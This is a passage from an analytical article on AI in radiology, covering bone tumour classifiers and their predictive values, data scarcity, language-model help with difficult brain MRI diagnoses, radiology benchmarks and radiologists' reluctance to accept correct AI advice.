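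Prevalence here is the share of lesions that are non-benign. The numerator is the share of all lesions that the model flags correctly, and the denominator adds those it flags wrongly. The table applies the sensitivity (57.2%) and specificity (74.8%) from the external test to 10,000 lesions, first at that test's prevalence and then at 1%, an assumed prevalence for lesions that general radiologists find by chance.

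| Out of 10,000 lesions | Prevalence 23.3% | Prevalence 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-benign lesions | 2,330 | 100 |
| Non-benign and flagged | 1,333 | 57 |
| Benign but flagged | 1,933 | 2,495 |
| Chance that a flagged lesion is non-benign | 40.8% | 2.2% |
| Chance that an unflagged lesion is non-benign | 14.8% | 0.6% |

At 1% prevalence, the model raises about 44 false alarms for every tumour it finds. Macmillan Cancer Support's *Bone cancer and sarcoma referral guidelines* advise British doctors to consider an appointment within 48 hours for a child or young person whose X-ray suggests a possible bone sarcoma, and within two weeks for an adult. If radiologists treated every flag as a suspected sarcoma, specialists would have to see 2,552 people urgently to find 57 tumours. The model flags a quarter of all benign lesions, although Li and colleagues argue that its specificity would protect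 specialist centres from too many referrals.

The calculation may overstate the number of false alarms. Pathologists had confirmed the tumours in the study, so a doctor had usually thought them worth removing or sampling. Benign lesions found by chance in general practice may look more obviously harmless. If specificity there were 95%, the positive predictive value at 1% prevalence would rise to about 10%.

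False reassurance is harder to fix. Li and colleagues write that the model's specificity supports "the confident dismissal of benign lesions", but confident dismissal depends on missing few cancers, and this model misses 43 of every 100 non-benign tumours. In the right-hand column, a negative result lowers a lesion's chance of being non-benign only from 1% to 0.6%.

Even a small false reassurance can do harm if it ends the investigation. Tang and colleagues describe how a benign explanation in a patient's notes can lead doctors at later visits to look for confirmation of it when they should be questioning it. They advise that a normal X-ray should not prevent an urgent MRI or referral if the doctor still suspects a tumour. The same caution should apply to a reassuring AI result, particularly if the pain continues.

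The model could still help with some borderline lesions. A flag multiplies the odds that a lesion is non-benign by 57.2 ÷ 25.2, or about 2.3, and no flag multiplies them by 42.8 ÷ 74.8, or about 0.57. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, based its suspected-cancer referrals on a 3% risk of cancer. At that threshold, the model would change the decision only if the risk beforehand was between about 1.3% and 5.1%. Below that range a flag would not raise the risk to 3%, and above it the patient should be referred whatever the model's answer. This is only a rough guide, because NICE chose its threshold for symptoms, not for lesions on X-rays. It also assumes that the radiologist can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, which is hard with a tumour they have seldom seen.

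### Why the models have so little data

Li and colleagues' hospital took about a decade to collect its 471 patients. The training set would have included roughly 65 of the 108 patients with osteosarcoma, about 19 of the 32 with giant cell tumours, and a handful with each rarer type.

Researchers seldom combine patients from many hospitals, although this is the obvious solution. Of the 325 studies of AI for bone and soft tissue tumours that Spaanderman and colleagues reviewed, 58.5% took their patients from a single centre. Only five studies made their data available, and another 82 promised to supply it on request. Researchers often don't keep such promises. In an investigation of data-sharing statements that Spaanderman and colleagues cite, 14% of the researchers replied to a request and 6.8% supplied the data. Developers outside the specialist centres also have trouble collecting their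 own cases.

Because of this shortage, most models are never properly tested on external data. Only 70 of the 325 studies (21.5%) used such data, and another 41 either had no independent test or did not describe one clearly. According to the sacral tumour study *Deep learning ensemble models for CT-based differentiation*, no earlier published study of such models had included an external test.

Existing external tests are usually small. Spaanderman and colleagues list the 20 externally tested studies that scored best against two sets of reporting and quality guidelines. These studies had between 30 and 388 external patients, with a median of 62, and in 12 of them all the external patients came from one centre. One of the models, like Li and colleagues', classified bone lesions on X-rays as benign or malignant. It found 90% of the malignant lesions in an external test of 96 patients, but the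 95% confidence interval ran from 74% to 98%.

Li and colleagues' disappointing result does not mean their model is worse than the others, because they gave it more chances to fail than any of those 20 models had, with 1,867 images from several sources. They also broke down its errors by tumour type, location and size, while fewer than 20% of the reviewed studies analysed their models' errors. Reporting only the AUC of 0.738 would have concealed the problem with giant cell tumours.

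### Learning from X-rays without labels

Pretraining on RadImageNet still requires experts to label more than a million images. Kim and colleagues avoided this by pretraining their model, SKELEX, on 1.3 million unlabelled bone and joint X-rays from a hospital in Seoul. They hid random parts of each X-ray and trained the network to fill them in. To do this well, it had to learn what bones normally look like.

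They then trained SKELEX to classify bone tumours, using labelled images from the same public collection that Li and colleagues used for their external test. It reached an AUC of 0.954, compared with about 0.90 for two networks pretrained on photographs. With only a tenth of the labelled training images, it still reached 0.903. For the small group of less common malignant tumours, its AUC was 0.992, compared with 0.828 for the best competing model. These scores are not comparable with Li and colleagues' 0.738, because SKELEX was trained on labelled images from the same collection it was tested on.

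SKELEX may also help with lesions that nobody has noticed. When Kim and colleagues hid a tumour completely, the network filled the gap with normal-looking bone. Comparing its reconstruction with the real X-ray produces a map of places where the bone looks unusual, without a radiologist having to draw a box. The maps highlighted tumours, fractures and arthritis. Kim and colleagues did not report whether radiologists found more tumours when they saw the maps.

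### Learning from written reports

Models that detect tumours on CT usually learn from outlines that radiologists draw by hand, and a single outline can take more than 30 minutes. Hospitals already have a written report for almost every scan. Bassi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Multi-Cancer Detection by Learning Segmentation from Reports*, developed a way to replace most of the outlines with these reports.

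Suppose a report mentions a 30 mm tumour in the spleen. A language model extracts the size and the organ. The training program locates the spleen on the scan and finds the 30 mm ball within it where the network currently gives the highest probability of a tumour. It then adjusts the network to raise the probability at the most likely points inside that ball and lower it elsewhere. It also compares the total tumour volume the network marks with the volume implied by the report. Early predictions may well be wrong, but the program repeats these steps on more than 100,000 scans.

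Bassi and colleagues applied this to tumours of the spleen, gallbladder, prostate, bladder, uterus, oesophagus and adrenal glands. A network trained only on 116,514 reports detected tumours better than one trained only on 870 outlines. Combining the two worked best.

They compared the combined version with six radiologists on 637 CT scans, many of which showed only small tumours. Three of the radiologists read each scan. At the same specificity of 96%, the model detected 75% of the malignant tumours and the radiologists 48%. The radiologists had two to eight years of experience and did not know the patients' medical histories, which would often have revealed the cancer. The test was therefore reasonably close to the situation in which radiologists find tumours by chance, but a poor measure of how well they do when they know why a patient is being scanned.

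The study compared the model with radiologists but did not show them the model's output, so it cannot show how many of the extra tumours radiologists would accept. False alarms are a problem here too. With a stricter cut-off, the model found 66% of the malignant tumours at 99% specificity. If one routine scan in 1,000 contained such a cancer, only about 6% of the model's alarms would be correct. Bassi and colleagues themselves warn of unnecessary follow-up tests and overtreatment.

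Learning from reports helps more when tumour outlines are scarce than when patients are. The training data had at least 2,527 scans with reports for each of the seven tumour types, several of which, such as prostate cancer, are common. England has about 580 new patients a year with bone sarcomas and giant cell tumours combined, so even a national archive would take years to collect that many scans for one of the rarer types.

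### Drawing more detailed outlines

When researchers have only a few dozen patients, they can try to get more information from each. In *The Three-Class Annotation Method Improves the AI Detection of Early-Stage Osteosarcoma* (2024), Hasei, Nakahara and colleagues had 468 X-rays from 31 patients with osteosarcoma just above the knee. A tumour specialist divided each tumour into three zones: the part inside the bone, the part in its hard outer layer, and the part that had spread beyond it. The specialist used MRI scans to see boundaries that were faint on the X-rays. The researchers then trained one network on the three zones and another on a single outline of the whole tumour.

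They tested both on 268 X-rays from 32 patients at a cancer centre in Osaka and 554 X-rays of normal knees from another hospital. Sensitivity was 96.6% with three zones and 95.5% with one, a difference of three X-rays that could easily be chance. Specificity was 90.1% with three zones and 96.2% with one, so the three-zone network raised 34 more false alarms. The AUC was 0.98 with three zones and 0.99 with one. Hasei and colleagues emphasise that the three-zone network detects tumours at lower scores, but a network's scores have no fixed scale, so detecting tumours at lower scores is not in itself an advantage. Despite the paper's title, these results do not show that the three zones improved detection.

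Both networks did far better than Li and colleagues' model, but their task was easier because they only had to distinguish osteosarcoma from normal knees, not from benign tumours. All the cancer images also came from one hospital and all the normal images from another, so differences in equipment or technique may have affected the scores.

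## Language models and difficult brain MRI diagnoses

The bone tumour models choose between a few fixed answers, such as benign or malignant. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can name any disease that its training text describes, including tumours so rare that no hospital could collect enough scans to train an image model. In the main experiments with radiologists, the radiologist described the scan in words, the model listed possible diagnoses from that description alone, and the radiologist decided whether to change their own list.

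Schramm, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Performing Best When Needed Least*, tested this procedure on 40 difficult brain MRI scans from a university hospital in Munich. Their 12 readers were four qualified neuroradiologists, four radiology trainees, and four trainees in neurology or neurosurgery who had no formal radiology training. Each case went through four steps:

1. The reader looked at the scan, along with a short medical history.
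2. The reader wrote a description of the main finding, listed up to three possible diagnoses and recorded how confident they were.
3. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, received the description and the clinical details and returned three diagnoses in order of likelihood.
4. The reader saw these suggestions and could revise the list.

An answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis was anywhere in the list of three. The researchers also gave the descriptions to two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but did not show the readers their suggestions. AuntMinnieEurope reported these results:

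| Readers | Correct alone | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy of the three models, given these readers' descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurology and neurosurgery trainees | 43.2% | 62.6% | 63.2–67.1% |
| Radiology trainees | 59.6% | 74.4% | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 78.8–83.8% |

Both groups of trainees improved significantly. The neuroradiologists gained about seven correct answers out of 160, which could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Even with the model, the radiology trainees scored about nine points lower than the neuroradiologists did without it.

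The study design probably overstates the model's benefit a little. Every reader answered alone first and then revised with the suggestions in view, so part of the gain may come from thinking about the case twice. A group that revised without suggestions would have shown how much. The scoring also lets readers accept advice at almost no risk, because they can replace a third diagnosis they have little faith in with the model's first.

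The 40 cases included tumours as well as vascular, degenerative, infectious, metabolic and congenital diseases, and the researchers chose them to be hard enough for a subspecialty examination in neuroradiology. The result therefore applies to difficult brain diagnoses in general, of which rare tumours are only some.

### Poorer descriptions, poorer suggestions

All three models did worst with descriptions from the neurology and neurosurgery trainees and best with those from the neuroradiologists, a gap of about 16 points. The quality of the description mattered more than the choice of model. The best model working from these trainees' descriptions scored 67.1%, while the weakest working from the neuroradiologists' scored 78.8%. An earlier version of the paper, *The Expertise Paradox*, gives slightly lower scores for these trainees' descriptions, which would widen the gap.

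So the readers who most needed help received the worst suggestions. They still gained the most, because even a mediocre list of diagnoses was much better than their own. But with GPT-4.1 they were right no more often than the models alone, which suggests that they could contribute little beyond the description. The neuroradiologists with GPT-4.1 did better than any of the three models.

Independent experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions the most correct and complete. The radiology trainees' descriptions were mostly correct but left more out, and the neurology and neurosurgery trainees' descriptions scored lowest on both measures.

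A language model that receives only a written description of a scan can easily miss a rare tumour if the description leaves out a key finding. Subependymal giant cell astrocytoma, for example, is a slow-growing brain tumour that mostly affects people with tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease. Suppose one reader reports a mass that takes up contrast agent in a lateral ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Several tumours fit that description. A second reader adds that the mass lies beside the opening through which the ventricle drains, and that small nodules line the ventricle's walls. The nodules are typical of tuberous sclerosis and make subependymal giant cell astrocytoma the obvious suggestion. A reader who does not know why the nodules matter may leave them out.

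In one of the real cases in the Munich experiment, a subependymal giant cell astrocytoma, GPT-4.1 suggested the correct diagnosis from a neuroradiologist's description, but apparently not from another reader's. Neither reader benefited. The neuroradiologist either rejected the suggestion or had already listed the tumour. In a case of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a viral infection of the brain, the model suggested the correct diagnosis to both a neuroradiologist and a neurosurgery trainee. Only the trainee benefited, but was still unsure of the diagnosis.

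None of the 12 readers was a general radiologist, but another study included reports by general radiologists. In *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT’s diagnostic performance with radiologists*, Mitsuyama, Tatekawa and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the written MRI findings of 150 patients with brain tumours. GPT-4's final diagnosis was correct for 80% of the reports by neuroradiologists and 60% of those by general radiologists. The two sets of reports seem to cover different patients, so differences between the cases may explain some of this gap.

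When GPT-4 could list several diagnoses, the gap almost disappeared. Its list included the right tumour for 95% of the neuroradiologists' reports and 93% of the general radiologists'. These general radiologists had evidently recorded enough for GPT-4 to list the right tumour, but not always enough for it to rank that tumour first. This result is more encouraging than the Munich one, at least for a radiologist who wants to know which tumours to consider before referring a patient.

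The Munich data are a poor guide to how much general radiologists would gain, because no reader in the study had long experience but little specialist knowledge. Schramm and colleagues found that the benefit from GPT-4.1 shrank with each additional year of radiology experience, which would imply that someone with 20 years of practice gains almost nothing, but their most experienced readers were all neuroradiologists.

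### Compared with an internet search

*Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with ordinary internet search, because radiologists without AI can still look things up. Six radiology trainees, with an average of six months' experience of brain MRI, each read 20 difficult scans with internet search and another 20 with Perplexity, a search chatbot that used GPT-4. The researchers swapped the two sets between groups of readers so that each scan was read equally often with each method.

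With the chatbot, the trainees listed the right diagnosis among their three in 70 of 114 readings (61.4%), compared with 53 of 114 (46.5%) with internet search. They took a little over seven minutes per case with either method and were no more confident with the chatbot. The gain of 15 percentage points is about the same as the radiology trainees' gain in the later experiment, even though the trainees in this study had internet access in both conditions.

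The chatbot listed the correct diagnosis in 73 of the 113 cases with complete chat logs. The trainees included it in their answer in 60 of those cases and overlooked it in the other 13. The chatbot listed an average of 7.6 diagnoses per case, so the trainees could easily miss a correct one. In another 10 cases, the trainees found the correct diagnosis even though the chatbot hadn't listed it, probably by searching the internet, which the rules allowed.

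In the logs, the trainees gave the chatbot inaccurate information in 9.2% of cases. One described a cavernous malformation, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels inside the brain, as lying outside the brain tissue. Another left out the bubbly appearance of a multinodular and vacuolating neuronal tumour, a rare benign growth, and received very unspecific suggestions. The word "juxtacortical", which correctly described the position of such a tumour, steered the chatbot towards multiple sclerosis. The chatbot itself made false statements in 11.5% of cases, mostly about what a disease looks like on a scan.

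A little training may reduce some of these problems. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, another Munich experiment, found that a ten-minute tutorial improved trainees' performance with a language model. But a tutorial on using the software cannot teach them to recognise the features of hundreds of rare diseases.

An arrow marked the abnormality on each scan, so the comparison with internet search tested whether trainees could name a lesion, not whether they would notice it. As in the later experiment, the cases included both rare tumours, such as haemangioblastoma, and other diseases. Tissue samples confirmed only 17 of the 40 diagnoses, so tumours were probably a minority.

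### A test on 127 confirmed brain tumours

*Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2026) included only tumour cases. Its 127 patients came from a South Korean hospital, and all had a diagnosis from surgery or biopsy. There were 15 patients each with glioblastoma, astrocytoma, oligodendroglioma, haemangioblastoma and lymphoma of the brain, and 10 each with medulloblastoma, pilocytic astrocytoma and ependymoma. The other 22 had ganglioglioma, dysembryoplastic neuroepithelial tumour or diffuse midline glioma, the rarest types, for which the hospital could supply only seven or eight patients each from a decade.

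Even glioblastoma, with about three new cases per 100,000 people a year, is a rare cancer by the European definition. Some of the other tumours, such as haemangioblastoma, are rare but benign.

Two neuroradiologists and three trainees saw selected images from each scan on a single slide, with the patient's age and sex. They gave up to three diagnoses, then saw suggestions from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could revise their answers.

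| Reader | First choice correct, alone → with AI | Correct within three, alone → with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainees | 48.0% → 58.8% | 62.5% → 81.1% |
| Neuroradiologists | 69.3% → 71.3% | 80.7% → 90.2% |
| Model alone | 50.4% | 85.0% |

The model was much better at producing a good list than at choosing from it. The neuroradiologists' lists improved by 9.5 points, but their first choices improved by only two points, which could easily be chance. Unlike the neuroradiologists in Munich, these two neuroradiologists had significantly better lists with AI, perhaps because a single slide gave them less information than a full scan.

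Unlike the readers, the model received a structured form as well as the slide. Another neuroradiologist, with ten years of experience, had examined the full MRI and recorded on the form each tumour's size, shape, location, contrast uptake and internal features. The trainees' improvement therefore partly reflects an expert's observations, as it did with the medulloblastoma model of Han and colleagues.

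The model also did better on the more common tumours. Its first choice was correct for nearly 90% of glioblastomas and about 80% of grade 2 and 3 astrocytomas, but only 40% of lymphomas. It was correct for about 36 of the other 86 tumours, or roughly 41%, based on these rates and the published case counts.

Radiologists should raise the possibility of lymphoma early. Doctors often give steroids to reduce the swelling around a brain tumour, but steroids can temporarily shrink a lymphoma and spoil the biopsy. If a language model lists lymphoma second or third, that could be enough to prevent this, so long as the radiologist gives the doctors the whole list.

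The 127 cases the hospital selected included no metastases, which are cancers that have spread to the brain from elsewhere and are the most common brain tumours in adults. General radiologists see far more metastases than gangliogliomas. A list full of rare tumours could distract them from the more likely diagnosis, but these cases provide no way to measure how often that would happen.

### Tumour or something else

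General radiologists may face the more basic question of whether a brain lesion is a tumour at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*. Six radiologists diagnosed 500 patients from written MRI findings, first alone and, six weeks later, with suggestions and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Brain tumour was one of 15 broad diagnostic categories. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and the juniors gained the most.

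In one case, a junior radiologist working alone mistook a brain abscess for a tumour, then corrected the diagnosis with the model's help. An abscess needs urgent treatment for infection, so distinguishing it from a tumour matters even before identifying the tumour type. However, the radiologists worked only from written findings, so someone else had already noticed and described every lesion.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the form of the input mattered. In a larger set of 4,293 reports, DeepSeek-R1 was correct for 72.0% of patients with the original free text alone and 87.1% with structured findings and clinical information. A second language model had structured the findings, which could make them clearer but could not add anything the radiologist had left out. A form with questions about specific features might help radiologists include those details, but the researchers did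 not test one in this experiment.

### Models that read the images themselves

A model that reads the scan directly would not depend on the radiologist's description. General-purpose models could accept images in 2025 but interpreted them poorly. In *Performance of GPT-5 in Brain Tumor MRI Reasoning* (2025), the best model in the GPT-5 family scored 44% on questions about glioblastomas, meningiomas and metastases, which are among the most familiar brain tumours.

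*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, using 50 images that each had a single clear diagnosis and were chosen to separate experts from novices. Four qualified radiologists scored 83%, four trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of five models, 30%. On the 13 MRI images, the qualified radiologists scored 98% and GPT-5 45%.

Two months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the same group reported that Google's new model had scored 51% through its web interface and 57% on average over three further runs. It is less certain that the model surpassed the trainees, because their published scores of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-ray cannot average to the reported 45%. If those three scores are right, the trainees scored about 56% overall, and Gemini 3.0 Pro only matched them.

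The group's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases. It requires a confidence rating with every diagnosis and lets the model answer "I don't know". Confident correct answers earn the most points, confident mistakes lose the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that in 2026, human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the experts.

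Because the scoring penalizes confident errors, a model can nearly match experts on accuracy and still score well below them. The maximum is 2,000 points for 200 cases, or 10 for each fully confident correct answer, and a fully confident wrong answer loses 10. A model that is always fully confident and right 60% of the time gains 1,200 points and loses 800, ending with 400. If it answered "I don't know" in half the cases it got wrong, it would score 800 points with the same number of correct diagnoses.

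General radiologists are less able than specialists to check a model's suggestion against the scan, so they have to rely more on the model's stated confidence. If the model answered "I don't know" when it was uncertain, they would have a good reason to refer the patient.

RadLE tests difficult cases, not all of which are rare. It included only diagnoses that both of its authors had seen within the previous five years, and one of the first 50 cases was acute appendicitis. Each case in the first version was a single image, whereas a brain MRI usually contains hundreds, so somebody had already picked out the part of the scan that mattered.

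General-purpose models have done worse on tests modelled on the British qualifying examination for radiologists. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a specialised radiology model, includes 70 mock X-ray papers in an older format and 16 in a newer one. None of the general-purpose models passed any of these papers, and on the newer ones they scored well below the pass mark.

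### Newer models and the reader studies

The readers in these experiments used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, all older than the models in RadLE 2.0. A newer text model would probably produce a better list from the same description. But it could not use a feature that the reader failed to mention, so it may be less helpful to readers who describe scans poorly than its test scores suggest.

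In the Munich study, the neurology and neurosurgery trainees received suggestions about 16 points less accurate than the neuroradiologists did, only because of how they had described the scans. If a model could read the scans well itself, both groups might receive equally good suggestions, and the least skilled readers would gain most. General radiologists could also benefit, though probably less, since their descriptions were already good enough for GPT-4 to list the right tumour in 93% of cases.

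But writing a description also makes the reader look carefully at the lesion before seeing any suggestion. A radiologist who only uploads the scan may have less to check the answer against. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that, in a chest imaging experiment, better explanations also made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give the same general radiologists suggestions based on their own descriptions for some cases and on the images for others.

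### AI-drafted reports

Some newer systems draft the whole report for the radiologist to edit. On 30 November 2026, the company Aidoc announced results for one of these, First Read, from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Subspecialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). With First Read, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays (Yesil, *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, 2026).

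These are relative reductions. If 20 in every 1,000 CT reports had contained a significant discrepancy without the drafts, a 45% reduction would leave 11. The system is still investigational. In June, the US regulator gave it a "breakthrough" designation for chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). That status speeds up review but is not an approval.

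The result is good evidence that recent AI can improve radiologists' reports on a large mixture of cases. Experiments with 40 difficult brain scans could not provide such evidence. The result provides much weaker evidence about rare tumours and none about brain MRI. If one scan in 5,000 showed a particular rare tumour, 20,000 scans would include about four cases. The drafts could have missed all four with little effect on the overall discrepancy rate.

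## Cases in which radiologists rejected correct AI advice

Readers who see a model's answers often remain less accurate than the model, so they must be rejecting some correct advice. All five juniors in the knee X-ray study remained less accurate than the model, and one musculoskeletal radiologist in Li and colleagues' bone tumour study barely improved. Two experiments, one on brain tumours and one on a bowel emergency in children, allow an estimate of how much correct advice readers reject.

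### Predicting contrast uptake in brain tumours

Radiologists usually scan a brain tumour before and after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent. Many tumours take up the agent and look bright on the second scan, which helps surgeons and radiotherapists plan treatment. Doctors sometimes prefer to avoid the injection, for example in children or in patients with kidney failure.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model and 11 consultant radiologists could predict contrast uptake from scans taken without contrast. The radiologists had 5 to 20 years of experience and worked at six London hospitals, some highly specialist and some more general. Each read 100 scans, 50 of which showed a tumour that took up contrast. They read the scans first alone and then, within the same week, with the model's prediction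 shown.

| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 79.8% | 51.5% |
| Radiologist with the model's prediction | 0.743 | 89.3% | 56.7% |
| Model alone | 0.824 | 92.0% | 72.7% |
| Model with the radiologist's view | 0.841 | 91.0% | 77.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The radiologists' sensitivity and specificity in the table do not average exactly to their balanced accuracy, apparently because the researchers used a different statistical method for each measure.

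With the model's help, the radiologists identified nearly as many of the tumours with uptake as the model did, but they often predicted uptake where the model had correctly predicted none. Of 50 scans without uptake, the model classified about 36 correctly and the aided radiologists about 28, so a typical radiologist rejected correct advice on at least eight scans.

Caution may explain some of this, since an unnecessary contrast injection usually does less harm than a missed tumour. But according to a companion paper by Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, the researchers had told the radiologists that about half the scans would show contrast uptake. Even with the model's help, the radiologists predicted uptake in about two thirds.

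Every radiologist read the scans alone first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing each case twice, as in the Munich study of GPT-4.1. The second viewing may also explain some of the fall in reading time from 46 to 31 seconds per scan.

### How the model used the radiologist's view

In the last row of the table, a formula made the decision. It combined the model's probability of uptake with the radiologist's yes-or-no answer and confidence rating. The researchers tuned three settings:

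- whether to use the radiologist's view on every scan or only when the model was uncertain
- which probabilities, within the range 40% to 60%, counted as uncertain
- how much weight to give the radiologist, from 10% to 80%

Suppose a formula takes a weighted average of the model's and the radiologist's answers. The model gives a 55% probability of uptake, and the radiologist is so sure there is none that the formula counts their answer as a 10% probability. If the model's weight is 60% and the radiologist's is 40%, the combined probability is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 10% = 37%, and the answer changes from yes to no.

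The researchers tested the formula fairly, tuning its settings on some of the readings and scoring it on others. But the formula beat the model alone by only 1.7 percentage points, and their confidence intervals (0.791–0.891 for the formula, 0.774–0.874 for the model) largely overlap. There is much stronger evidence that the model alone did better than the aided radiologists.

### Experience, and an unfamiliar task

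Among radiologists using the model, those with more experience were more accurate. Years of experience explained 38% of the variation in accuracy with the model and 16% without it, though the 16% was not statistically significant. Ruffle and colleagues suggest that experience helps radiologists use AI on tasks that demand specialist training. With only 11 readers, however, the difference between 16% and 38% could easily be due to chance. This result also concerns radiologists' accuracy with the model, not how much the model improved it.

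Predicting contrast uptake is a different task from diagnosing a tumour. Doctors already knew that every patient had a brain tumour or had had surgery for one, so the radiologists did not have to detect the tumour, identify its type or judge whether it was malignant. Radiologists also seldom need to make this prediction in ordinary work, because they can inject contrast and see the uptake on the scan.

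All 11 radiologists regularly reported brain tumour scans, so they were not general radiologists in this field. But they had little practice at this particular task, just as general radiologists have little practice with rare tumours, and they still overrode a model that was better at it.

### A bowel emergency on children's X-rays

In the second experiment, readers rejected the model's warnings of intussusception, an emergency in which one part of a young child's bowel slides into the next and can block it. Ultrasound detects intussusception reliably, but many hospitals cannot offer it at all hours, so doctors often start with an X-ray.

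*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on X-rays of 158 children from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. Ultrasound had found ileocolic intussusception in 49 of the children. Two trainees and a paediatric radiologist read the X-rays first without the model and then, six months later, with its scores and heat maps. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

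| Reader | Cases found, alone → with AI (of 49) | False alarms, alone → with AI (of 109) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-year trainee | 29 → 25 | 49 → 8 |
| Second-year trainee | 21 → 20 | 14 → 8 |
| Paediatric radiologist | 23 → 25 | 12 → 7 |
| Model alone | 40 | 20 |

The model's sensitivity was 81.7%. The three readers' overall sensitivity was 49.7% without its help and 47.6% with it, while their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%, so they used the advice to rule out disease rather than to find it. The model missed nine cases, and the readers missed 24, 29 and 24 with its help. At most nine of each reader's misses were cases the model had also missed, so together they rejected at least 50 of its 120 correct warnings.

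The first-year trainee may have diagnosed intussusception only when the model agreed. If the two made their mistakes independently, that rule would give a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 92%, close to the trainee's actual 51% and 93%. But the trainee also had six more months of training before the second reading. This trainee accounted for 41 of the 52 false alarms that the group avoided.

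This is a poor use of the model for a screening test, because a false alarm leads to an ultrasound scan, whereas a missed case can lead to a dead or perforated bowel. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the group's AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.79, but none of the three readers individually scored above 0.73 with AI.

Some cases of intussusception were hard to see on the X-ray even for someone who knew the diagnosis, so the readers could not always confirm a correct warning by looking again. General radiologists would have the same problem. However, intussusception is not a tumour, and three readers, two of them trainees, are too few to represent general radiologists.

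### Why radiologists discount advice

Neither experiment tested why the readers rejected the advice, but one likely reason is confidence in their first judgement. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues asked eight radiologists to judge 75 prostate MRI scans each before seeing a model's answer. The radiologists initially disagreed with the model 181 times. They kept their own answer in 144 of these cases and were right in 64 of those. The model was right in 109 of the disagreements, but the radiologists switched to its answer in 29 of those.

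This reluctance also appears outside prostate scans. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements during colonoscopy. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so their reluctance also protected them from errors.

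Another possible reason is that radiologists do not know how often the model is wrong, though telling them may not be enough. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists were shown a chest X-ray model's accuracy figures and 50 examples of its output before they began. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

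Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists gave their own assessment a weight of 0.88 and the model's prediction a weight of 0.26, when the correct weight for each was 1. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray. As a result, the model's predictions helped when they were confident that an abnormality was absent but did harm when they were uncertain.

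Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist their own past results beside the model's. In the next round, the radiologists also saw the model's answer from the start. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, their accuracy was 65.7% before this feedback and 64.7% after it.

Longer experience may change behaviour more. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a US hospital system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right or stopped checking it so carefully, but the study's data cannot show which.

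General radiologists have little chance to learn whether AI advice on rare tumours is correct. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that people cannot tell whether advice was correct without timely feedback, and a general radiologist who refers a patient may never hear the final diagnosis. Even a radiologist who followed up all five bone sarcomas expected in a career would learn little, because a model that is wrong 45% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of getting all five right. Some distrust is therefore reasonable, even if it leads the radiologist to reject correct advice.

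### The argument for letting the model decide first

If radiologists cannot tell good advice from bad, hospitals could let the model make the initial decision and ask a radiologist only about some cases. The accuracy figures favour this, since the model alone did better than the aided radiologists in the brain tumour experiment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This shortfall was largest when the AI alone did better than the people alone.

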